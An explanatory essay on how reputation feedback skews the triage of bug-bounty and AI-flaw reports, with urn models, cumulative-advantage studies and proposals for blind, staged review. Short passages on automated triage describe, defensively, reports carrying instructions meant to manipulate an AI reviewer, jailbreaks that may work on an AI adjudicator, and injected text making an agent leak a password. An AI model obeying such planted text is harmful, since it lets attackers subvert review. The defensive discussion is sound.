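The simplest model of this feedback is the Pólya urn. An urn holds three red balls and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same color. The balls represent two submitters' reputation points, and the draws represent an adjudicator dividing attention between the submitters in proportion to their points. Both submitters' reports are equally likely to be valid, and each one that proves valid earns its submitter a point. Invalid reports add no points, so they only slow the process down.

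Suppose the leader has three points and the newcomer has one. There is a 75% chance that the leader earns the next point, which raises their share to 4/5, and a 25% chance that the newcomer does, which lowers the leader's share to 3/5. The leader's expected share is then

(3/4 × 4/5) + (1/4 × 3/5) = 3/4

The leader gains more often, but a gain adds only 5 percentage points while a loss takes away 15. These effects cancel for any numbers of points *a* and *b*:

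*a*/(*a* + *b*) × (*a* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 1) + *b*/(*a* + *b*) × *a*/(*a* + *b* + 1) = *a*/(*a* + *b*)

The leader's expected share therefore stays at 75% forever, although the two submitters deserve equal attention.

Individual cases vary around this average. If the scores start at 3 to 1, the newcomer ends up ahead one time in eight. If both start with one point, every final split is equally likely, so half the time one of them ends up with at least three quarters of the points. Larger starting scores make early luck matter less. If both started with 100 points and earned 7 for each valid report, as on HackerOne, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

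The outcome changes if attention grows faster or slower than points do. The table starts each case at 3 to 1.

| How the adjudicator divides attention | Leader's chance of earning the next point | Leader's expected share after that point | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 50% | 70% | Equal shares |
| By the square root of points | 63% | 73% | Equal shares |
| In proportion to points | 75% | 75% | 75% on average, but varies |
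| By the square of points | 90% | 78% | One submitter, usually the leader, earns every further point |

When attention is proportional to the square of points, the newcomer has a 68% chance of never earning another point. The newcomer's prospects are even worse if the team sorts its queue strictly by score and never reaches the end, because whoever is ahead gets every check.

Under proportional attention, a newcomer who is more accurate than the leader eventually catches up, but how long this takes depends heavily on the difference in accuracy. Ignoring chance, a newcomer who is right 80% of the time would catch up with a leader who is right 40% of the time after about 25 checks combined. If the rates were 60% and 50%, it would take nearly 2,700.

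A whole group's ranking by influence can also become fixed. In *Reputation-Driven Voting Dynamics*, Bhat and Redner (2019) modeled voters with different amounts of influence. When two voters disagree, the more influential one wins the other over and gains a fixed amount of influence. The gaps between voters widen over time, so a single win becomes less likely to move a voter past the next one. The model doesn't make influential voters more likely to be right. In another version, a win moves the voter up one place in a ranking. The gaps then can't widen and the order keeps changing, but a large group takes far longer to agree.

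### Scores that cannot recover

In the proportional urn model, a newcomer always has some chance of getting attention. A program that stops reading reports from people with poor scores removes that chance and also loses the evidence that could correct a mistaken score.

Suppose 100 newcomers are each right half the time. A program checks two reports from each and stops reading reports from anyone who was wrong both times. On average, it drops 25 people, each with a score of 0%. Another 25 were right both times and have a score of 100%, but the program keeps checking their reports, so their scores fall towards their true accuracy of 50%. The people it dropped keep their undeserved 0% because it checks none of their later reports. In the end, the average recorded accuracy of the whole group is about 37.5%, although everyone in it is right half the time.

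The program's staff would have trouble noticing the mistake. They would have a list of 25 people who had never sent a valid report, and no later reports to contradict it. If they tested their scoring system on the reports they did check, it would appear to work well.

Newcomers can be stuck in the same way before their first report, because they need attention to build the record that would earn it. Software designers call this the cold-start problem. It can also affect a whole type of failure. If early adjudicators dismissed reports of flattery as trivial, a system that ranks new reports by past acceptance rates would put later ones at the back of the queue, even after evidence of harm had emerged elsewhere.

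### Head starts that nobody earned

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports two experiments in which songs gained head starts by chance. A total of 14,341 participants visited a website where they could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The site randomly assigned the others to one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero, so no song had an advantage until the first listeners made their choices.

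Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently, and a song's success differed more from one world to another than chance alone would explain. Success was more unequal and harder to predict in the experiment where the site listed songs by popularity than in the one where they appeared in a grid in random order. The best songs, as judged by the independent group, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any outcome was possible for the rest.

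A bounty queue sorted by reputation resembles the song list sorted by popularity. Flaw reports can usually be judged on firmer evidence than songs can, so a report of a dangerous failure that anyone can reproduce would probably succeed in most worlds, as the best songs did, provided somebody reads it. Luck is likely to matter more when the failure is moderately serious and the policy is vague.

A misleading ranking can also reduce the total benefit. *Leading the Herd astray* (2008) describes a later experiment of this kind, in which researchers showed participants false popularity figures for songs. It reports that this weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity, and that participants downloaded fewer songs overall.

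The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt and three colleagues went further by handing out head starts themselves. They did this on four websites: Kickstarter, where people fund projects; Epinions, a review site; Wikipedia; and Change.org, which hosts petitions (Healy 2014, *Success breeds success up to a point*). On Kickstarter they chose 200 projects and donated to a random half, according to National Geographic. Of the projects they donated to, 70% attracted further donations, compared with 39% of the rest (Gaskell, *Success breeds success with crowdfunding*).

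Larger gifts increased later success little more than small ones did, according to Stony Brook University's *Study shows success breeds success*. In a proportional urn model, larger gifts would have had a larger effect, since adding one point to a score of 1 to 1 gives an expected share of 67%, and adding four gives 83%. The feedback on these sites therefore seems weaker than proportional, which would allow gaps to shrink over time.

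The effect was weakest for petitions. In the original experiment, extra signatures on Change.org did not significantly raise the rate at which other people signed. *Success breeds success in collective political behavior*, by van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues, reports a later experiment with 400 closely matched petitions that started with different numbers of signatures. More early signatures attracted more later ones, but the effect was small.

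A head start can also change how hard people work. In *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, Restivo and van de Rijt (2012) gave awards to randomly chosen contributors from Wikipedia's most productive 1%. The recipients became six times more likely to receive further awards from other people, but their productivity also rose by 60%. If awards were proportional to work, the extra work would explain a 1.6-fold increase, and the first award itself probably caused the remaining, nearly fourfold increase.

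Undeserved bad scores don't always last. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment by Muchnik and colleagues on more than 100,000 comments on a discussion website. A random initial upvote made further upvotes more likely, while a random initial downvote attracted more downvotes but also enough upvotes to cancel them out. Both groups received more votes in total than untouched comments, so the downvoted comments got more attention and other users could correct their scores. When a bug bounty program wrongly marks a report as not applicable, the submitter may instead get less attention from then on, and there is no crowd reading the report to correct the mistake.

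### Just above and just below a funding line

These online experiments mostly concern small rewards, but *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) examines whole careers. The "Matthew effect" is sociologists' name for the tendency of past success to bring more success. A Dutch program ranks applications from recent PhDs and awards €250,000 grants to the best ones. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff had almost identical scores, so which of them won was close to random.

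| | Just below the line | Just above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Later applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Later won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Were full professors in 2018, 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had received about €180,000 more in later grants than the narrow losers, up from €40,000 after four years. Yet winning produced no jump in publications or citations, so better research doesn't seem to explain the later success. Bol and colleagues suspect that reviewers gave applicants credit for the earlier grant, but acknowledge that that grant may have given the winners more time to write a good proposal.

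Part of the gap arose because some narrow losers stopped applying. Among those who applied for a mid-career grant, about 44% of the narrow winners and 25% of the narrow losers got one. If the losers had applied as often as the winners, and the additional applicants had succeeded at a rate between 25% and 44%, the 16-point gap in mid-career grants would have shrunk by about five to eight points.

Evidence from other countries suggests that the Dutch result was unusually large. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison across 14 programs run by six funders in Europe and North America. Near the cutoff, 20% of early winners and 18% of early losers received later funding. Previous winners were more likely to apply again, but the study found no sign that reviewers gave them higher scores. In the United Kingdom, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication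 outcomes* found that winners later received more research income but did not produce better academic results overall. Among women, however, winners' citations improved relative to those of non-winners, so an early award may sometimes create real merit.

These studies suggest that rejecting someone's early flaw report could do lasting harm even if later adjudicators are fair, because the submitter may not submit again. Bol and colleagues recommend telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came. An adjudicator could likewise tell a submitter that a failure was real but already known, or that it did not appear in ten reruns, instead of only closing the report.

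A bounty platform could also copy the research design. If it invites its 100 highest-ranked submitters to a private program, it could check a year later how those who had ranked 91 to 100 compare with those who had ranked 101 to 110. The comparison should use only reports to public programs, since both groups can submit to those.

### What bug hunters and Quora users say

Some bug hunters interviewed for *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023) said that people without a reputation aren't taken seriously. This is a cold-start problem. Akgul and colleagues point out that hunters usually build a reputation by reporting valid bugs, which makes it hard for beginners to start. Each interview covered only some topics, so the number of hunters who complained doesn't show how common the experience is.

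In a separate survey, 159 hunters rated reputation ninth out of ten benefits of bug hunting, ahead of only non-cash rewards such as merchandise. Under the statistical model behind this ranking, a hunter would rate money above reputation about 80% of the time. Akgul and colleagues were surprised, because earlier research had suggested that reputation might matter as much as money.

The survey doesn't refute the interviews. Reputation can be an obstacle for hunters even if they don't see it as a reward, and they may care more about what a reputation gets them than about the score. They ranked invitations to private programs fourth among 13 platform features, and the reputation system that helps determine those invitations twelfth. The sample also leaves out many of the people a reputation system would hurt most. Akgul and colleagues recruited most participants from hunters who already had a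 public bug report, and they acknowledge that they probably missed people who had wanted to take part but couldn't.

Invitations can also widen an early lead. Nine interviewees said that private programs have fewer hunters, which makes it easier to find a bug that nobody else has reported, although three others said private programs were just as crowded as public ones. If the nine are right, an invited hunter will build a better record than an equally skilled hunter who has to compete in public programs. The difference between their scores would then be partly due to the invitation.

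Reputation can also affect votes when anyone can see who wrote something. *Who Is Authoritative?* (Paul, Hong and Chi, 2012) studied Quora, a question-and-answer site where people use their real names. In interviews with ten users, participants said that people with many followers received votes even when their answers weren't the best. One added that once a long answer has many votes, "nobody sees any of the other answers", which leaves newer and better ones without the votes they need to rise. Votes were also unevenly distributed. Among 9,383 people whose answers received votes, the average was 5.1 votes and the median was one, though this could mean that a few people wrote much better answers.

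Quora also ranked answers partly by how good the writer's earlier answers had been, and gave more weight to votes from people with good records. Some users worried that this would entrench the leaders further. Paul and colleagues did not measure whether it did. Participants generally thought good answers received votes.

### Decay, caps and reserved attention

Platforms can try to reduce an early lead by giving old verdicts less weight. HackerOne, for example, counts only verdicts from the past year when it checks whether a reporter has the Signal a program requires. But discounting old verdicts doesn't necessarily reduce a lead, because if every score shrinks by the same percentage, a reporter with three times another's score will still have three times as much.

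In the proportional urn, that kind of decay makes entrenchment worse. Old points fade, so a submitter who goes long enough without a success has almost no points left and is very unlikely to be checked next. Eventually one submitter has practically all the points. If the score starts at 3 to 1, the early leader ends up in that position 75% of the time.

Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, combines decay with several other remedies in a set of rules for AI agents that jointly decide what to add to a shared knowledge base. An agent's reputation is its share of good outcomes, and the counts of good and bad outcomes both shrink while it is inactive. At the rate Johnson tested, they halve in about 69 rounds. An agent with 90 good and 10 bad outcomes would then have 45 and 5, so its score would still be 90%. But if its next ten outcomes were bad, its score would fall to 75%, compared with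 82% without decay. An idle leader therefore keeps its high score until new outcomes arrive, but bad ones then lower it faster. Johnson warns that rapid decay can also make honest agents lose their reputation when they take part less often. Among people who report AI failures, rapid decay would most hurt those who rarely find one.

Johnson's rules also set a minimum weight for each agent's vote, so that no agent loses all influence, and a maximum, so that no agent dominates. Johnson concedes that an adversary can get around the maximum by spreading influence over many accounts, since accounts for AI agents cost almost nothing to create. Agents with more computing power can also take part more often and so earn more reputation, and Johnson knows of no way to solve this within the rules.

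In Johnson's simulation of 100 agents, a separate limit on "farming" reputation slightly reduced accuracy. With the limit, 82.6% of the items the agents accepted were good, compared with 83.8% without it. Removing the limit raised the Gini coefficient of reputation from 0.105 to 0.124, on a scale from 0 (complete equality) to 1 (maximum inequality). Johnson considers the lost accuracy a reasonable tradeoff for fairness. But the Gini coefficient measures inequality whether or not it is deserved, and the simulation included malicious and careless agents who ought to have lower scores. Since accuracy was higher without the limit, some of the inequality the limit removed was probably deserved.

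Hiding votes until everyone had voted helped much more than reputation weighting. Some of the simulated agents copied whichever voter had the highest reputation, and removing this rule lowered the share of accepted items that were good by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 3.2 points for removing reputation weighting. A panel that judges flaw reports could adopt the same rule with little extra effort. But the simulation doesn't show how real AI agents or people would behave. Its agents also updated reputations mostly by agreement with the majority, so it has the same circularity as other methods that estimate accuracy from votes.

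Johnson also used the rules to rescore 1,670 notes from Community Notes. On notes with 5 to 15 ratings, the rules matched the official result 99.5% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a simple majority. On notes with more than 200 ratings, they matched it less often than a simple majority did, at 95.0% compared with 98.2%. The official result isn't necessarily correct, but the pattern suggests reducing the weight of reputation as other evidence accumulates, so that an early lead matters less in the cases with the most evidence.

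None of these measures ensures that anyone checks a newcomer's work. Johnson's rules put newcomers' contributions in a separate queue for closer scrutiny and let newcomers review other agents' work only after they have built a record. Newcomers can build that record provided that somebody works through the queue. A bounty program could reserve a share of its checks for people without a record, which is narrower than randomly reviewing reports from everyone with a low rank.

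In the urn, reserving even a small share of attention removes the permanent advantage. Suppose the adjudicator divides a fraction *f* of checks equally and the rest in proportion to points. The leader's expected lead over an equal share then shrinks roughly in proportion to

(total points)^(−*f*)

If *f* is 20%, the leader's share falls from 75% to about 62.5% as the total grows from 4 points to 128. If *f* is 50%, the share reaches that level when the total is about 16 points. A larger reserve therefore reduces the leader's share sooner, but the team confirms fewer true reports at first. With the earlier illustrative rates of 60% for established submitters and 10% for newcomers, a team that moves 20 of its 100 checks to newcomers would confirm 50 true reports instead of 60. It would recover some of that loss later if the checks revealed skilled newcomers who kept submitting.

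The reserve also has to count people instead of accounts, or one person with many accounts could take most of the places.

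## Using the track record at one stage and hiding it at another

A developer can use submitters' records to decide which flaw reports to read first, and still hide those records from whoever judges the reports. This takes at least two people, or one person and some software. An intake officer looks up the submitter's record and sets the report's place in the queue. An adjudicator then judges the report without seeing the submitter's name. Once the verdict is final, the intake officer pays the reward, gives credit and updates the record.

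This order follows from Bayes' rule, since a submitter's record is most informative before anyone has tested the report.

The order of the queue can reveal who submitted a report. If adjudicators know that reports from established submitters come first, they will guess who sent the first report of the morning. The intake officer can prevent this by using rank to choose each day's reports and then shuffling them.

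### Staged review at NASA and in crime laboratories

NASA's *Dual Anonymous Peer Review (DAPR)* describes a staged process in which a panel rates research proposals without knowing who wrote them. When the ratings are final, the panel receives a second document about each team's expertise and resources, but only for the highest-rated proposals. NASA began with nine programs in 2020 and planned to make the process its default in 2025.

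In three astronomy programs, the success rate of smaller universities and colleges more than doubled after the change, while those of large research universities and government laboratories barely changed. The comparison covers about 4,500 proposals before the change and 1,000 after it. It was not randomized, so part of the increase could have another cause. The Hubble Space Telescope had introduced a similar process two years earlier, in 2018. According to *(Un)conscious Bias in the Astronomical Profession* (2020), women's proposals had a higher success rate than men's that year for the first time in 18 years (8.7% versus 8.0%). A gap that small in a single year could easily be chance.

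NASA has a stronger reason to look at track records than an AI developer does. The panel has to know whether a team can do the work a grant will pay for, while someone who reports a flaw has already done the work.

A fingerprint examiner's judgment is a closer equivalent of the verdict on a flaw report. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* cites an experiment in which examiners re-examined prints they had already judged. They changed 17% of their earlier judgments when researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. *Biased and Biasing* describes a remedy called linear sequential unmasking, in which examiners study the evidence before they see potentially biasing information. The FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on this order partly because an official inquiry had found circular reasoning behind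 one of its mistaken identifications.

Some forensic scientists object that context makes verdicts more accurate. In response, *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a model by Bill Thompson in which irrelevant information leads examiners to accept weaker evidence, which raises the risk of convicting an innocent person. A submitter's record, however, is relevant because it helps predict whether a report is valid. Hiding it loses some information, but an adjudicator who can rerun a prompt can usually make up for the loss with extra reruns.

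### One report from arrival to payment

Suppose a hospital pharmacist with no track record of reporting finds that a chatbot sometimes tells parents to give a small child an adult dose of a painkiller. She submits the prompt, the model version and the name of the app, and says that 4 of her 20 runs gave a dangerous answer. She also includes a screenshot showing her account name, a link to her blog post about the problem and a sentence about her 15 years of experience.

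The intake officer removes the account name and the link, but tells the adjudicator that the failure is already public. Organizations that receive flaw reports told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know whether a flaw is public to set priorities, yet only two of the surveyed forms, CERT's and Google's, include the question. The officer also cuts the pharmacist's sentence about her experience. NASA likewise forbids applicants to promote their past accomplishments, even anonymously. The pharmacist can still use her expertise by citing the dosing guideline that the chatbot contradicted, which the adjudicator can look up.

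NASA may mark down a proposal that reveals its authors, and it can decline the most serious violations without review. A developer shouldn't apply that rule to reports of model failures, because a flaw is just as dangerous when the submitter forgets to crop identifying details out of a screenshot.

The pharmacist's lack of a record would put her report low in the queue, but the officer also considers the possible harm and moves it up. The adjudicator then follows the developer's standard rule of 30 reruns, none of which produces a dangerous dose. If the failure really occurred in one run out of five, the chance of 30 clean runs would be 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%, so the adjudicator suspects the test conditions were different.

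The adjudicator writes a question, and the officer passes it on to the pharmacist. She replies that she had mentioned her child's age in an earlier conversation and the app had remembered it. The officer forwards that fact without her greeting or signature. With the same memory in place, 5 of 30 reruns (17%) give a dangerous dose. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 7 to 34%, so the result is consistent with her figure of 20%.

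The adjudicator rules that the failure occurs and breaks the developer's policy on medical advice, and gives it the second-highest of four severity levels. The officer waits for this ruling before reconnecting the report with the pharmacist's name, checking that the company can pay her and asking whether she wants public credit. If her identity matters to the verdict, the officer can reopen the case but has to record the reason. The PLDI conference had a similar exception in 2016. Its chair would reveal an author's identity when a reviewer couldn't otherwise assess the paper, though Le Goues and colleagues say the chair did this extremely rarely.

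Paying a fixed amount for each severity level keeps the reporter's name from influencing the payment. GitHub replaced its ranges with fixed amounts in July 2026, but it still pays more for the same flaw in its private program than in its public one. Under the staged design, the pharmacist would get the same amount as anyone else.

An outside organization could handle intake, as NASA does for pilots' reports. Longpre and Appel propose a Disclosure Coordination Center that would receive flaw reports and send them to every affected company. Such a center could also keep the reporters' names and pass questions on to them.

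Some reports can't go through these steps. Possessing evidence that a model produces child sexual abuse material may be a crime, so FLARE-AI directs people who find such a flaw to the appropriate authorities instead of forwarding their reports.

### How many valid reports each method finds

Suppose a team receives 1,000 reports and has time to read 300. Established submitters sent 200, of which 60% are valid, and newcomers sent 800, of which 10% are valid. In total, 200 reports are valid, or 20%. The real share may be similar, since HackerOne said in 2026 that it had confirmed about 25% of findings on its platform as exploitable.

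The team could read reports in random order or start with those from established submitters. It could also have software try to reproduce every reported failure first, then read only the reports that pass. Suppose this check passes 90% of valid reports and 10% of invalid ones.

| Method | Reports read | Valid reports found | From established submitters (of 120) | From newcomers (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
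| Random order | 300 | 60 | 36 | 24 |
| Established submitters first | 300 | 130 | 120 | 10 |
| Reproduction check on every report | 260 | 180 | 108 | 72 |

Using track records more than doubles the number of valid reports the team finds, but the team still misses 70 of the 80 valid reports from newcomers. With the reproduction check, which doesn't use names, the team finds 50 more valid reports than it does with track records and has time left to review another 40 reports.

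The check may also be affordable. Elastic pays between $0.80 and $4.90 for each automated attempt to reproduce a software vulnerability, so 1,000 attempts would cost at most $4,900. Elastic estimates that each report takes a person 30 to 60 minutes, so having 740 fewer to read would save 370 to 740 hours.

A 90% pass rate for valid reports is hard to reach with a language model, though. The software would need to rerun each prompt 22 times to catch 90% of failures that occur in one run out of ten. The 10% pass rate for invalid reports is also optimistic when the dispute is about policy. Software can confirm that a chatbot gave a rude answer, but not that the answer matters. If the check passed half of the invalid reports, the team would have 580 reports to read and would again have to choose among them.

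Now suppose newcomers use AI tools to send 8,000 reports, of which the same 80 are valid. The original check passes 980 reports, 180 valid and 800 invalid. If the team reads 300 of these in random order, it would find about 55 valid reports. If it starts with reports from established submitters, it would find 123, but only 15 would come from newcomers.

The team could avoid ranking people if it had a stricter check. To cut the number of reports to 300, the check would have to pass at most 1.5% of invalid reports while still passing 90% of valid ones. If reports had to pass the original check twice and the errors in the two runs were independent, only about 242 would remain, but they would include just 81% of the valid ones. In practice, an invalid report that passes once will often pass again, so more invalid reports would get through.

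### Deposits, proof and automated triage

A deposit makes people risk their own money on a report. In *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, the programmer Bram Cohen suggests about $100, refunded to anyone who made an honest mistake. Suppose instead that a program keeps the deposit whenever a report is invalid, and the reward is $5,000. Someone with a 1% chance of being right can expect to win $50 and lose $99, so they would lose money on average. A newcomer with a 10% chance can expect to win $500 and lose $90. But with a $10,000 reward, the person with the 1% chance roughly breaks even, so the deposit has to rise with the reward.

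A deposit of $100 matters little to a security firm, but it could stop a student or a researcher in a poor country from reporting. It also makes little sense when the reward is small, as with GitHub's $250 for low-severity flaws, because a submitter would need at least a 29% chance of being right to break even. The pharmacist in the example may not want a reward, so for her a deposit would only be a risk. She would also need a traceable payment method, which would make it harder to stay anonymous. A program could reduce these problems by letting each person have one open report without a deposit.

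Refunds bring back favoritism, because someone has to decide whether a mistaken submitter was honest. The adjudicator should make that decision before learning the submitter's name. Cohen also warns that fraudsters could set up fake programs to collect deposits.

The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, avoids that incentive. Submitters must destroy a small amount of cryptocurrency before they can send a report, so the foundation gains nothing by rejecting a report. Submitters aren't reimbursed even if they are right. The foundation still warns that a large increase in reports has slowed its replies, so the fee hasn't solved the problem of volume.

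The foundation also requires a working proof of concept, which demonstrates that the flaw can be exploited. Its guidance for AI agents lists the checks in order: whether the target is in scope, whether the flaw is serious enough, whether the proof is the right type and whether it works. None of these checks uses the submitter's identity. GitHub has introduced a similar requirement and treats a report as incomplete if it describes what an attack could do without demonstrating it.

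These rules make submitters do work that would otherwise fall to the adjudicator. Their benefit depends on someone running the proof instead of asking a language model whether it looks right. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* attributes the success of XBOW, an AI system that found 285 vulnerabilities, to fixed, non-AI tests of its findings. AI agents used by the Ethereum Foundation also found real bugs, but most of their findings were false positives that people had to sort out, according to The Block's *Ethereum Foundation says AI agents find real bugs* (2026).

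Fixed tests also suit some AI failures. If an attacker's text can make an AI agent leak a password, a tester can plant a fake password and see whether it reaches an outside server. Testers can't use this kind of test to judge whether medical advice is dangerous. Even a working demonstration may fall outside a program's policy. GitHub, for example, generally holds users responsible for a language model's unexpected output if they chose to give the model untrusted text.

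A strict proof requirement would also exclude someone who saw a serious failure once and can't reproduce it. A developer could accept that person's transcript if it can find the conversation in its own logs. In *Verifiable Bug Bounties in the Age of AI slop*, Joseph (2026) proposes cryptographic proofs that would let a bounty program verify a report without trusting the submitter. For AI failures, similar methods might prove that a transcript came from the developer's server. But the submitter could have run the prompt a hundred times and sent only the worst answer, so the adjudicator would need to rerun the prompt to estimate the failure rate.

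Automated triage can do much of the testing. Elastic's system rejects about 70% of reports without trying to reproduce them. When it tries, it confirms the finding about half the time. The other attempts often fail because the researcher tested an old version or because the software was behaving as intended. These reports had already passed an earlier screening, so the results don't show how automated triage would perform on every report.

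Automated triage also gives attackers a new target, because a report can contain instructions meant to manipulate the AI that reads it. Elastic therefore doesn't let its AI send messages or approve payments, and it runs submitters' reproduction steps on temporary machines that shut down after 30 minutes. The danger is greater with reports about AI models, because a report of a jailbreak has to include the jailbreak, which may also work on the AI adjudicator. A developer could run the prompt on a separate copy of the model and show the adjudicator only the answers, although those could also contain manipulative text.

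### Appeals without the name

All of these systems will reject some valid reports, so submitters need a way to appeal. Lee explains that on HackerOne, commenting on an automatically closed report sends the report to a person. A blind appeal would also hide the submitter's name and the first verdict from that person, who might otherwise defer to either.

Suppose each adjudicator wrongly dismisses 20% of valid reports and wrongly accepts 10% of invalid ones. Everyone whose report is dismissed appeals to a second adjudicator, and a third decides if the first two disagree. If their mistakes are independent, the share of valid reports dismissed falls from 20% to 7.2%, while the share of invalid reports accepted rises only from 10% to 10.9%. If the second adjudicator could overrule the first alone, the share of invalid reports accepted would rise to 19%.

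The improvement would be smaller if adjudicators tended to make the same mistakes, for example because they all misunderstood a policy. Appeals also take time away from new reports. A program could limit each person to a few unsuccessful appeals a year, and the intake officer could enforce the limit without telling the adjudicator.

### Reading some reports at random

A program that never reads low-ranked reports can't find out whether its ranking is wrong, and this missing data keeps undeserved bad scores in place. The same problem applies to reports that an automated check rejects. A program can find these mistakes by reading a random sample of low-ranked and rejected reports. It should mix the sample into the normal queue so that adjudicators don't know which reports had a low rank.

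In the queue of 1,000, the reproduction check rejects 740 reports, including 20 valid ones. If the team uses its 40 spare readings on a random sample of the rejected reports, it will find about one valid report. Finding none would prove little, since as many as 7% of the rejected reports, or about 53, could still be valid. After 12 such months, the team would have read 480 rejected reports and found about 13 valid ones. It could then estimate that between 1.6% and 4.6% of rejected reports were valid, and compare the rates for newcomers and established submitters as it read more reports.

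The team loses more by reading the sample when it has no time to spare. With 8,000 newcomers' reports, it would have to divert 30 readings to the sample from the lowest-priority reports that had passed the check. About 8% of those reports are valid, so the team would miss two or three of the 123 valid reports it would otherwise have found, and the sample would probably contain no valid reports to replace them. That is a fairly small loss for measuring an error that would otherwise go unseen.

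### Judging the same reports with and without names

*From Reviewers' Lens* compared the outcomes of similar reports from different people, so it couldn't separate favoritism from differences between the reports. An experiment could separate the two by giving the same report to two adjudicators and randomly choosing which one sees the submitter's name and record. Both would follow the same rules and separately record the number of reruns, whether the report was valid and how severe the flaw was.

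The number of reports needed depends on the design. Suppose a developer instead used two independent groups of reports, one with names and one without, and wanted to distinguish an acceptance rate of 50% from one of 60%. With an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the standard formula gives

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4)/0.1² ≈ 384

A slightly stricter version gives about 390 reports in each group, or 780 verdicts.

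Using the same reports in both conditions can reduce that number, because differences between reports no longer add noise. If the two adjudicators disagreed on 20% of reports, about 155 reports and 310 verdicts would be enough. If they disagreed on half, the experiment would again need about 390 reports. A short pilot could measure how often they disagree.

The developer should run the comparison separately for established submitters and newcomers, which doubles these numbers. Otherwise, showing names could raise one group's acceptance rate by ten points and lower the other's by ten, yet appear to have no effect.

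The developer could rerun disputed prompts a hundred times or more to learn which verdicts were right. For disputes about policy or severity, it could ask a panel that doesn't know the submitters' names, although that would show only how the panel interprets the policy. During the experiment, the developer could pay for any report that either adjudicator accepted, so no submitter would lose money because of the random draw.

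### Slow redaction, small teams and long waits

Only reports that reach an adjudicator need identifying details removed. Redacting 260 reports at five minutes each takes about 22 hours, compared with 130 to 260 hours to read them. Forms can hide the name fields automatically, as NASA's do. The chairs of the three 2016 conferences told Le Goues and colleagues that blind review added little work, although the submitting authors did most of the redaction. If a flaw is causing serious harm, the developer should start fixing it at once and redact the report later, before the decision on severity and payment.

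Extra effort to hide identity should go to the reports whose writers are easiest to recognize. At PLDI, 13% of papers attracted three or more guesses about their authors, and these papers accounted for 40% of all guesses.

A small team will recognize some submitters whatever identifying details it removes. If its regular submitters specialize in different kinds of failure, the topic alone may identify them. When Gloire and Mitra gave a language model possible authors from unrelated fields, it kept the true author on its shortlist 84% of the time. But some committee members at PLDI and the other conferences felt sure they knew who an author was and were wrong.

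A team of two can still divide the work, with each person handling intake for the reports the other judges. Someone working alone can set the form to hide the submitter's name until the verdict is complete. If adjudicators think they recognize a submitter, they can say so and pass the report to a colleague. To check for conflicts of interest without revealing authors, the PLDI chair sent committee members lists that mixed possible conflicts with random names. A developer could do the same before assigning reports.

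Putting a report low in the queue is effectively refusing it if nobody ever reads it. Ellis writes that Bugcrowd designed its queues never to dismiss a real vulnerability, which worked only while plausible but false reports were rare. A program can move reports up as they wait so that each one eventually reaches the front, but this works only if the team can keep up with new reports. If 1,000 reports arrive each month and the team can read only 300, another 700 will go unread each month, however the queue is ordered.

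In that case, the developer should tell submitters that it won't read their reports, so they can go elsewhere. Similarly, when Google paused part of its open-source program, it announced the change and directed researchers to its other programs, including one that pays for security improvements, as Markovic reports. Programs can also protect urgent reports by setting a deadline for reviewing them. HackerOne says it validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours in October 2026, despite near-record volume.

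Credit for finding a flaw should depend on when a report arrived, not when someone read it. Otherwise, a newcomer could report a flaw first and lose the reward to an established submitter whose report went to the front of the queue.
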